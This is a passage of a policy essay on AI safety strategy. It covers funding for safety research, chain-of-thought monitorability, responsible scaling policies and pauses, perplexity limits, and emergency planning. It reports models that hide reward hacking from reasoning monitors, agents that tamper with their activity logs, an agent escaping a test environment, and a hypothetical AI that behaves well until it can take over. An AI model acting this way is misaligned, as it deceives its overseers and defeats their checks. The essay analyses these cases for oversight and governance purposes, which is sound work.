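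Measurement is the kind of safety research most likely to be useful whatever kind of AI arrives, because nearly every other safety decision depends on knowing what a model can do, but it doesn't remove the dangers it finds. The other three kinds rest on different assumptions, which is a good reason to fund all of them. Suppose one monitor reads a model's reasoning and catches 80% of serious misbehaviour, while a detector on its internals catches 50%, and the two fail independently. Together they miss 10%. If the next model stops writing down its reasoning, the detector still catches half of the misbehaviour, but a company that invested only in the monitor catches none.

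### What developers spend

OpenAI made the best-known promise about safety research in July 2023, when it set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. It pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (Kahn, 2024) cited people familiar with the team who said that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power and never gave it close to 20%.

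Outsiders would have found the pledge hard to check even if OpenAI had kept it. It covered a fifth of the compute the company had secured by mid-2023, which would become a smaller share of the total as the company secured more. If the total tripled every year, the same amount would be about 0.7% of it (20% ÷ 27) three years later. The wording also left open whether the team would get its compute evenly over time or mostly at the end.

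No frontier developer appears to publish audited figures for safety research today. Staff numbers are also scarce, and some come from former employees. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, told Fortune in August 2024 that the company's staff working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to 16. This is an informed estimate, but it comes from a critic of the company and is now more than two years old. For the whole field, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) put safety at 1% to 3% of AI publications and called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Publications are a poor guide to what companies do, because companies keep much of their research private.

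The figures also depend on what counts as safety. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, of whom 50 study catastrophic risk and 200 train models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. It could truthfully report that either 5% or 25% of them work on safety. The computing power that OpenAI uses to monitor its models is a safety expense, but it is an operating expense rather than research.

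Companies' stated goals give a little evidence of their priorities. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) pointed out in November 2026 that Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of some of its highest-priority goals, had no goal for alignment. Anthropic may still do a lot of alignment research, but outsiders can't hold it to a target it hasn't set. A spending figure would be more trustworthy if the company defined safety research, stated the total, and let an embedded evaluator check both against its internal records.

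### A penalty in the wrong place

An accident at Google shows how a small mistake in training can damage a method of oversight. Models sometimes earn a high score by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model asked to fix a program might write code that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers. Google meant to penalise shortcuts but accidentally applied the penalty to a model's written reasoning as well, so the model could lose reward for discussing a shortcut.

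To estimate the effect, Google analysed a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. Cheng quotes the results:

| What Google measured | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Features of solutions associated with shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Shortcut-related language in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

After this training, the model's solutions suggested that it was taking more shortcuts than before, even though open discussion of shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61%. Anyone who judged the training by the reasoning alone would have thought it was a success. A model can avoid the penalty either by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them, and in the second case it can still get the reward that the shortcut earns.

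This rough calculation assumes that the 26% rise in suspicious features reflects an equal rise in actual shortcuts. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 were silent and 89 open. By the end there would be 126, about 46 silent and 80 open. Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled. Open ones would have fallen by only a tenth, so most of the 61% drop would have come from the model writing less about each shortcut. A monitor that caught every shortcut the model mentioned, and no others, would have gone from missing one in nine to missing more than one in three.

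Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. Shortcut-related language stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. But this was one small run, and counting words and code features measures shortcuts only indirectly.

The result is more convincing because OpenAI had found something similar. In *CoT Monitoring* (2025), OpenAI used GPT-4o, an older model, to read a newer model's reasoning, and caught far more reward hacking than it could from that model's actions and outputs alone. When OpenAI then trained a model against such a monitor, the model eventually learned to hide its intentions while continuing to cheat. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) use Google's accident to explain why the company doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

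### Why leaving reasoning alone is cheap

A developer can follow this practice by hiding the model's written reasoning from whatever assigns rewards, while still penalising bad answers and actions. This takes no extra chips and needn't delay a release, though the developer does need to check its training systems for the kind of mistake Google made. The practice keeps the reasoning useful as evidence for monitoring. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors with access to reasoning did better than monitors that saw only actions, and that longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor.

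The main drawback of not training on a model's reasoning is losing training methods such as process supervision, which rewards good reasoning steps as well as good answers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that process supervision might be the right choice even if it makes reasoning harder to monitor. A developer would need strong evidence to justify that choice, because training on reasoning may remove its means of noticing that the training has gone wrong.

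It may be possible to restore a model's monitorability after training has reduced it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a training method that rewards a model's reasoning for being informative about its output. The method uses no monitor, so the model can't learn to fool one. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, in one case through training against a monitor, and all three improved. These were research models, however, and a company would be unwise to make a frontier model's reasoning harder to monitor in the hope of reversing the change later.

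Developers have to give up more to actively preserve readable reasoning than to avoid damaging it. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a developer could sometimes replace a model with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model was as capable and easier to monitor, but used more computing power overall. A developer might also have to turn down a more efficient design because it does more of its reasoning in a form people can't read. Commercial pressure would affect these decisions much more than decisions to avoid damage.

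### What could make readable reasoning obsolete

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had trouble controlling what they wrote in their reasoning, which made it harder for them to hide anything there. By November the company expected this advantage to shrink. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) identified two causes. Models that predict text better or have certain designs can solve more problems without writing anything down. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give a model more control over what it writes.

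AISI has measured both changes. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技, gives the figures. GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing out any steps, compared with about six minutes for the previous best. Recent models were also better at leaving a specified topic out of their reasoning when told to, though they had difficulty sustaining this over tens of thousands of words.

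A change of design could leave people with no written reasoning to read. In latent reasoning, a model does all its thinking in its internal numbers. Experts interviewed by AISI disagree about whether such designs will become standard. According to *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a "looped transformer", which passes information through some of its layers repeatedly, so it can do more work before writing each word.

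Monitoring still has some use despite these trends. AISI considers it valuable, especially when misbehaviour is difficult to conceal or takes a lot of reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their own activity records, but that their reasoning remained transparent when they did so. Stealing a model or sabotaging a long research project would probably take more than 40 minutes of thought, so models may still have to plan the most dangerous actions in writing. That could change within a few generations of models.

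Developers should measure how readable each new model's reasoning is before committing to a design. Cheng notes that nobody knew how well Gemini 3.1 Pro could control its reasoning when Google released it, because the test didn't exist yet. The tests are still crude. *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* points out that researchers often rely on rules of thumb to decide whether a model misbehaved, and the resulting errors make their estimates of readability less reliable. Constantin (2026) explains in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the EU's code of practice requires developers to report on monitorability to the AI Office, so at least one regulator should see the trend.

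### Whether safety research always helps

Some safety research makes AI more capable. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback to teach AI what people want, and the technique also helped turn language models into popular products such as ChatGPT. It made models better behaved but also brought money and competitors into the field, and people still disagree about whether it reduced risk overall.

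Readable reasoning can also help others copy a model's capabilities. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes an OpenAI experiment in which smaller models trained on a larger model's exact reasoning did better on coding and defensive security tasks than those trained on summaries. OpenAI therefore hides the exact reasoning from customers. In its internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. O'Shei objects that customers need to see the reasoning to stop an agent that is going wrong. A company can meet part of this objection by letting its own monitors and outside evaluators read the full reasoning and by alerting customers to signs of trouble.

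Developers can check for spillover by asking whether a rival that cared nothing about safety would pay for the result. If it would, the research may speed up the race, and somebody would probably fund it anyway. Such a rival would pay for a method for making agents follow complicated instructions, but it would have little reason to pay for a test of whether a model is hiding its abilities.

Companies can also present general gains in capability as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) combined each model's results on many general tests into one capability score, then calculated how closely results on various safety tests correlated with that score across models. The correlation was strong for many safety tests, including a popular test of truthfulness, so a company could do well on them just by building a more capable model. On other tests, such as one for knowledge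 useful in making weapons, more capable models looked more dangerous.

A property can still matter for safety if it improves along with capability. If more powerful models do give fewer false answers, they are safer in that respect, whatever the reason. The study is more useful for deciding what to fund, because a safety budget does the most good where ordinary progress won't help. Readable reasoning is a clear example, since it has been getting worse as models improve.

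*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This could be the result of safety research, general progress or both. Google's accident is also a reason to check whether testers looked for cheating in the solutions or only in the reasoning.

Research can also do harm by giving false comfort. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in 2025, says in the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* that a misaligned AI's best strategy might be to behave well until people had given it enough power to take over. Until then, it would pass every test of its behaviour. The experts AISI interviewed disagree about how much developers can learn from "honeypots", staged opportunities for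 a model to misbehave. A developer can limit this risk by deciding before each test which result would make it delay a model.

### Cheap measures that spread

Karnofsky argues that a company at the frontier can reduce risk far beyond its own models by making safety measures easy to adopt. It develops a measure on a competitive product, finds a version that places very little burden on the business, and shows that customers will accept it. Other companies can then copy the measure and stay competitive, and legislators can require it without facing the objection that it is impossible. He expects "very big safety benefits" for a small sacrifice if a company chooses well. One example he gives is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters that make it much harder to trick a model into helping with dangerous requests.

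The benefit of a new safety measure depends on how many other companies adopt it. Suppose it halves the risk from each company that uses it, and the company that invented it accounts for 20% of the total risk. If no other company adopts it, total risk falls by 10%. If companies that account for another 50% also adopt it, total risk falls by 35%.

Karnofsky's own description of the industry is a problem for this argument. He sees little point in safety-minded companies dropping out because he thinks many of their competitors don't believe in the risks or don't care about them. Such competitors have no reason to adopt a measure that only prevents catastrophe, even if it takes just 1% of their computing power. They are more likely to copy one that also protects their reputation or pleases customers, as filters against misuse do. Karnofsky answers that responsible companies can attract better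 recruits and so put pressure on the rest. He also thinks the world can't get to a low level of risk without government policy.

Another objection is that the measures most likely to spread are the easiest to adopt, which may not be the ones that matter most. The history of readable reasoning supports this worry. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect whether a model's reasoning can be monitored. The paper's contributors included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Amazon, but the practice it recommended was easy to adopt. A year later, OpenAI released Astra, which appears to do less of its reasoning in visible text. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the 2025 paper, has warned against a race into unmonitorability. Companies easily agreed not to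 damage readable reasoning by accident, but they would find it much harder to agree to give up a better model to preserve it.

Critics also argue that Anthropic encourages racing by trying to stay at the frontier, which could cancel out the benefit of any safety measures it spreads to other companies. Karnofsky has a large financial stake in Anthropic through his wife, one of its founders, and his interviewers at 80,000 Hours note that nobody could see him as independent. But his argument doesn't depend on trusting him, because outsiders can check how many companies adopt a measure and how well they carry it out. The argument is strongest for measures that are nearly free and gets weaker as the cost rises.

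### Whether to wait until AI can do the research

If AI will soon be able to do safety research, a developer might save its money until then. Karnofsky thinks even a few months of roughly human-level AI could yield "millions of person-years" of safety work. For example, 300,000 copies of a model, each working ten times as fast as a person, would do a million person-years of work in four months. A thousand human researchers working for three years would add 3,000 person-years, or only 0.3% more if the AI's work were equally good.

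If developers wait for AI to do safety research, someone will still have to check its work. A misaligned model could produce alignment research that looks sound but leaves the model's own faults in place, and people would need reliable tests, detectors and readable reasoning to notice. They can't safely rely on the model they're checking to invent those tools. Developers will also lose some options while they wait, such as choosing whether to build the next generation of models on designs that hide their reasoning.

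It is also unclear when the opportunity will come. In October 2026, Google found that AI was automating some parts of its AI research, but that people remained involved and the whole process had not sped up significantly. A developer could reasonably leave future AI the large, repetitive tasks with checkable answers, such as testing thousands of variations of a safeguard. But it should work now on making AI systems trustworthy as researchers.

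A developer should also decide in advance how much computing power safety will get once AI can do the research, because the same computing power could go to making AI more capable. If AI could do a million person-years of research, 2% of the computing power would give safety 20,000 person-years, and 20% would give it 200,000. OpenAI's broken pledge suggests that a company under pressure will not set aside the larger share at the last minute, so the commitment needs a clear definition and someone outside the company to check it.

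### Safety research in the four scenarios

Safety research is most valuable if it is ready before the fast scenario begins, because staff would then have only months to understand each new generation of models. They could follow the work of AI researchers by reading the models' reasoning, until one of those models found a more efficient design that didn't need readable reasoning. Work on model internals is the main fallback. It is less mature, which is a reason to fund it early.

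In the gradual scenario, customers will pay for much of the research that makes models reliable. A safety budget would do more good on problems customers don't notice, such as models recognising when they are being tested. Cheap measures are also most likely to spread in this scenario, because many comparable companies can copy each other over several years.

In the state-directed scenario, safety research on training models to follow their operators faithfully could do harm, because it also makes them more useful to a government, or a faction within one, that wants to seize power. Security measures that stop anyone from secretly training a model to be loyal to them help against this, and Karnofsky includes them in his list of promising projects. Methods that companies published before a takeover would remain available to the government's staff and to its critics, but the people running a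 secret project might not disclose whether they used them.

In the diffused scenario, research helps defenders most if developers publish it. Small developers can adopt free tools that they couldn't have built, and published measurements of leading models help defenders prepare. Good training protects less because people who have a model's weights can train the safeguards away. Readable reasoning doesn't help if only the person misusing the model reads it.

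## Commitments to slow or stop, and plans for emergencies

A developer may finish a dangerous model before the safety research is done. It then has to decide whether to wait, usually while customers, investors and rivals give it reasons to go ahead. With an if-then commitment, the developer makes that decision in advance. It promises to have a stated safeguard in place if a model reaches a stated capability or shows a stated danger sign, and to delay the model if the safeguard isn't ready.

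Such promises look well suited to uncertainty because they cost little unless the danger appears. If a delay would cost a company $10 billion and there is a 10% chance that it will have to delay, the promise costs $1 billion on average, plus the cost of testing. People who disagree about whether the danger will appear can also support the same promise, since those who doubt it will appear don't expect to have to delay. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea before he joined Anthropic, called these policies a "robustly good compromise" in *We're Not Ready* (2023). Paul Christiano, another early advocate, thought good policies could dramatically reduce risk, but warned in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that voluntary ones were no substitute for regulation.

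### The parts of a promise

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, which set out the risks a developer tests for and what it will do when a model reaches given levels. Four more companies joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks published by December 2025. A complete if-then commitment has five parts, and many of these frameworks lacked at least one.

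| Part | What the company has to settle | Frameworks that cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Which abilities would make a model too dangerous without new safeguards | 9 of 12 |
| Test | How to measure those abilities without underestimating them | 7 of 12 |
| Required safeguard | How to prevent misuse of the model and theft of its weights | 12 of 12 for misuse, 11 for theft |
| Decision | Who oversees the policy | 12 of 12 |
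| Consequence of failure | When to halt release or development | 9 of 12 for release, 8 for development |

OpenAI's framework, for example, sets two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model crosses the "High" threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI may not release such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model crosses the "Critical" threshold if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. That model needs safeguards even during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

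Only Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 had every part, including conditions for halting both development and release. Amazon, xAI and South Korea's Naver set conditions for halting a release but not development. That omission matters most in the fast scenario, where the main danger comes from models that a company uses internally. Strong and weak promises also count equally in these totals. For example, xAI described thresholds that it "may utilize".

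### Where promises break

People can disagree about what counts as "meaningful", and testing hasn't settled the question. In May 2025 Anthropic added stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-funded randomised trial. By the time laboratory studies finish, more powerful models are available. This leaves a wide grey zone in which a company can't show convincingly that the risk is either low or high. A cautious company can apply its safeguards throughout that zone, as Anthropic did, but it will struggle to convince rivals and governments to do the same.

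Some thresholds also depend on what competitors do. The test in Meta's framework is whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. Once a rival sells a model of similar ability, Meta could argue that its own no longer meets that test.

Tests can also miss abilities, yet xAI and the coding start-up Magic set thresholds without promising to bring out a model's full abilities, and both relied heavily on benchmark scores. Timing is another problem. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in 2024 the company began to reassess models after six months' worth of improvements instead of three, or after a fourfold increase in effective computing power, because frequent testing left too little time for thorough testing. This makes sense in the gradual scenario, but in the fast scenario six months of improvements could include several generations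 of models.

A company may also promise a safeguard that it can't build. Anthropic's old policy implied that the company would one day have to protect its model weights from state-backed thieves. RAND's highest security level may still be out of reach, so a developer that crossed a threshold requiring that level might have to stop, perhaps for years, to keep its promise.

The people who judge whether a model has crossed a threshold know the consequences of deciding that it has. Karnofsky felt an "enormous amount of pressure" at Anthropic to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities or that safeguards were on track, although he doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions.

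If each of the five parts has an 80% chance of working, and they fail independently, the whole promise has only about a 33% chance of working (0.8⁵).

### Clauses that relax the promise

METR suggested from the start that a developer might continue past its limits if rivals were creating unacceptable risks and the developer had tried every other way to prevent them. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

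Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research centre, describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* how Anthropic broadened its version of this clause. At first it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version of the policy, it applied whenever another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

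Each company has good reason to want such a clause, because stopping achieves little if a careless rival carries on. But if every company has one, the least careful developer sets the standard for all. Developers also can't see inside each other's laboratories, so two careful companies might each relax their safeguards, wrongly believing that the other already had.

Isaak Mengesha, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, makes a related criticism in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026). Mengesha approves of promises that openly depend on what others do, but objects that the conditional clause only weakens a commitment and does nothing to limit the harm. A better clause would add an obligation when a rival goes ahead, such as spending on public defences. Anthropic partly did this in its second version by also promising to press the American government to act.

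### Why Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required the company "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. It separates Anthropic's own plans, which don't depend on what its rivals do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's existing protections against chemical and biological misuse stayed in place, but security against state-backed thieves became a recommendation.

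Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: ambiguous test results made it hard to persuade others that a threshold mattered, governments had put competitiveness ahead of safety, and a company acting alone might be unable to build the safeguards for more capable models. The policy adds that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

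Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also argues that the old promise was distorting Anthropic's judgement, because an honest finding that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced a very damaging pause with little benefit to the public. Under the new policy, the company can report a high risk without automatically having to stop.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations involving models that could dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. These conditions are demanding, and Anthropic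 itself decides whether they are met.

Many critics thought Anthropic had broken a promise. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another wrote that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment, but points out that the company had always kept the right to revise the policy. That is accurate, but it gives people less reason to rely on the next promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some outsiders now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless. Anthropic revised the policy three more times in about three months, reaching version 3.3 by 26 May.

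Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer honesty about its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also value its new Risk Reports, which come out every three to six months and cover some internal models. But they think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will weaken their promises without becoming more open. They would have liked more unconditional promises, such as minimum staffing for safety goals or board approval for models above a certain capability.

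The old policy worked best when it demanded something difficult but achievable. Karnofsky credits it with getting Anthropic's filters against chemical and biological misuse to work well, because they required many departments to cooperate and the policy made them a priority for every department. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. The filters' success is a good argument for replacing impossible security targets with achievable ones, but a weaker one for dropping every promise to pause, since Anthropic could have kept a promise with a time limit.

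Karnofsky doesn't believe any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. Events since then partly support him. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a test environment. Both this pause and OpenAI's two-week pause earlier in the year were responses to visible incidents. There is much less evidence that crossing a threshold in a test would persuade a company to stop.

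### Whether to pause alone

The arguments about pausing alone change with the scenario.

| Scenario | For pausing alone | Against pausing alone |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | The leader can study a model before using it to build the next one | A less careful rival may automate AI research first |
| Gradual | Holding back one product to fix a known fault costs little | Customers move to similar models, and a long halt costs the company staff and influence |
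| State-directed | A public refusal might make legislators question a national project | The government can take over or hire a competitor, and rival states needn't slow down |
| Diffused | The company doesn't add a stronger model for others to copy | Existing models keep spreading, and defenders lose a careful supplier |

A company's lead limits how long it can usefully stop. A developer that is four months ahead can pause for three and still be ahead. If it pauses for a year, its nearest rival will be ahead for the last eight months, which is a serious problem only if that rival is less careful. The leader therefore needs to know who is second and how far behind they are. This is one reason a lone pause in the earlier worked example was worthwhile only if the fast scenario had a probability above about 31%.

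A pause could also reduce risk by alarming other people. Williams and Freund think it would have been a credible signal, because a company wouldn't give up so much unless it took the danger seriously. Karnofsky thinks that without clear evidence of danger, most people would see it as a false alarm and some companies close behind would treat it as an opportunity. He accepts that pausing alone to raise the alarm might be the best choice in some future situation, but he objects to promising it in advance.

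The disagreement is mostly about how convincing the evidence would be at the time of the pause. A company that might want to pause as a warning should therefore prepare evidence that outsiders can examine, and tell governments beforehand what it would want them to do. Holding back one model until staff have fixed a specific fault is much easier to justify, because the company gives up less, the delay has a clear end point, and the benefit doesn't depend on how others react.

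### Agreeing on common limits

If all the leading developers stopped at the same point, none would fall behind the others. OpenAI's leaders used to doubt that anyone could arrange this. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that stopping the creation of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would require "something like a global surveillance regime".

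By autumn 2026 OpenAI was asking for limits, though not for a permanent ban. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, argued in September that developers couldn't keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer". Mink reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown* that he wanted mandatory standards enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. In November he suggested a measure called perplexity, which Stanciuc (2026) describes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. A week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed requiring developers to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and said the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

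Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pre-training. If p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(average of −ln p).

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Better models have lower perplexity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who prefers this measure to a limit on computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

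The proposal is an if-then commitment for a whole industry, but it lacks several necessary parts. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman don't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and published Anthropic's own figures in return. But he argues that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so stay under the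 limit. They still think a limit would be good, though not as good as other ways of slowing down, and harder to game than a rule that only requires a company to write a viable safety case.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much a cap might slow progress. Among reasoning models with published weights, general capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). At that rate, a year's progress would take about 1.9 years under a cap. The real delay would probably be shorter, because companies that couldn't improve pre-training would put more effort into everything else. Ivanov also doubts whether the result would hold for the leading closed models.

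A limit on perplexity might slow the loss of readable reasoning that comes with better text prediction, but a shift towards reinforcement learning could undo this benefit to oversight. Any such limit should therefore come with direct tests of whether people can still follow a model's reasoning.

### The antitrust problem

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement not to build better models could look like an agreement to give customers an inferior product, and good intentions might not excuse it. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger public safety.

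Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea as one that developers could adopt individually. Acting individually carries less legal risk than a joint agreement but gives each company less assurance that the others will follow. Published guidance from regulators would help companies understand which discussions are safe. A law that set the same limit for everyone would largely avoid the problem, though an American law wouldn't bind developers in China. Rivals would also need ways to check each other's compliance.

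### When prevention fails

Safeguards that stop 99% of dangerous failures still let one in 100 through. Mengesha argues that companies' frameworks focus on preventing failures and neglect how companies, governments and others would respond together afterwards. The frameworks have no clear plan for a model that copies itself to outside computers but can't improve itself, or for a cyberattack that disables safety systems in a biology laboratory. In such a crisis, the people in charge might be discussing their plans with each other for the first time.

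Mengesha's explanation is that a company pays the full cost of preparing but shares the benefits with others. For example, an emergency team might cost a company $20 million a year and prevent $100 million of expected harm. If the company would have borne 5% of that harm, the team saves it only $5 million, so it has no financial reason to pay for the team, even though society would gain $80 million overall. Companies also prefer to keep their plans vague, because precise ones limit their managers' freedom and weaken their bargaining position with regulators.

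Uncertainty about the danger makes cooperation harder still. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to together contribute enough money to avoid a climate disaster. When they didn't know the threshold for disaster, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted it to succeed. Ambiguous test results could undermine cooperation between AI companies in the same way.

The argument is most convincing for emergencies that involve several organisations. A company already has strong reasons to prepare for incidents on its own systems, because it will suffer much of the damage and embarrassment.

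### A registry of response plans

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, in which organisations would explain in advance how they would react to particular emergencies. It would work in four steps:

1. An independent panel with changing members writes a library of possible emergencies.
2. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies file plans that state what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside.
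3. A public authority compares the plans and looks for gaps, overlaps and conflicts.
4. The participants rehearse, and the panel updates the library after drills and real incidents.

For example, a developer might count on cloud providers to find a stolen model, while the providers expect the police to tell them what to look for. Comparing their plans before a theft would reveal this gap. The full plans would stay confidential, because thieves and rivals could learn from them.

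Governments could encourage serious plans by offering good participants access to public computing power or eligibility for contracts. Participants could also post a bond and forfeit it if they failed to act when the trigger in their own plan was met. A basic version could start without these incentives and would need only scenarios, willing participants, a body to review their plans, and regular exercises.

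Nobody has tested the registry, and the evidence for it comes mostly from other fields. Under the International Health Regulations, governments must report certain disease threats within a fixed time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has a common scale for describing nuclear incidents. Those systems developed over decades, and they deal with events that are easier to classify. Even so, many countries have struggled to build the capacity the health rules require.

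Mengesha acknowledges that participants could file impressive plans they can't carry out, that the panel could choose the wrong scenarios, and that everyone could become overconfident. Unannounced drills would expose many unworkable plans. The basic version is also cheap and easy to change, so it is worth trying despite the limited evidence.

### What one company can do first

Without waiting for others, a developer can test for dangerous abilities, hold back a release until a specific safeguard works, and rehearse its emergency plan. These measures are useful in all four scenarios, and their downsides have a clear limit. The emergency plan should name the people who can shut down a model at any hour and include working contacts at the developer's cloud providers and in government. The promise to hold back a release will be more reliable if an outside evaluator helps judge whether the model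 has crossed the threshold.

A company can also state exactly where it would stop if named rivals did the same. This would restrict the company very little until the rivals accepted, and it wouldn't have to give up its lead. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' safeguards is a less precise version of this offer. A more precise one would be easier to accept, but a public invitation to competitors might create antitrust problems, so the company would be wise to make the offer through a government.

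Long pauses and limits on perplexity need much wider participation than a registry, which helps its members even if there are only three. One careless developer near the frontier can defeat a pause or a limit by continuing its work.

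## Practices that help in some futures and harm in others

A developer can publish its model weights, compete to stay at the frontier, or release its models as soon as they work, all without cooperation from rivals. Experts disagree about whether each of these practices improves safety or makes a catastrophe more likely, often because they expect different futures.

### Publishing model weights

Outsiders can learn much more about a model when they can inspect its weights and training materials. Ai2, a nonprofit institute, publishes both. In September 2026, it described how Goodfire used its materials to trace unwanted behaviour back to individual training examples, then tested fixes that kept the wider benefits of the training.

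Most open releases allow less than this. In *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, examined sixteen notable releases and found that none came with the full recipe for the training data, so researchers would struggle to repeat Goodfire's work on them. Goodfire also studies OpenAI's models from inside the company, so publishing weights isn't the only way to allow such research. But OpenAI chooses who gets that access and can end it.

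Published weights also spread power. Mozilla cites a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease with a model on their phones. No company or government can cut off their access to these models. If the main danger is that a few people will control the most advanced AI, it helps if everyone else has models that are nearly as good. However, large models take a lot of computing power to run, so whoever owns the most chips would still get the most out of them.

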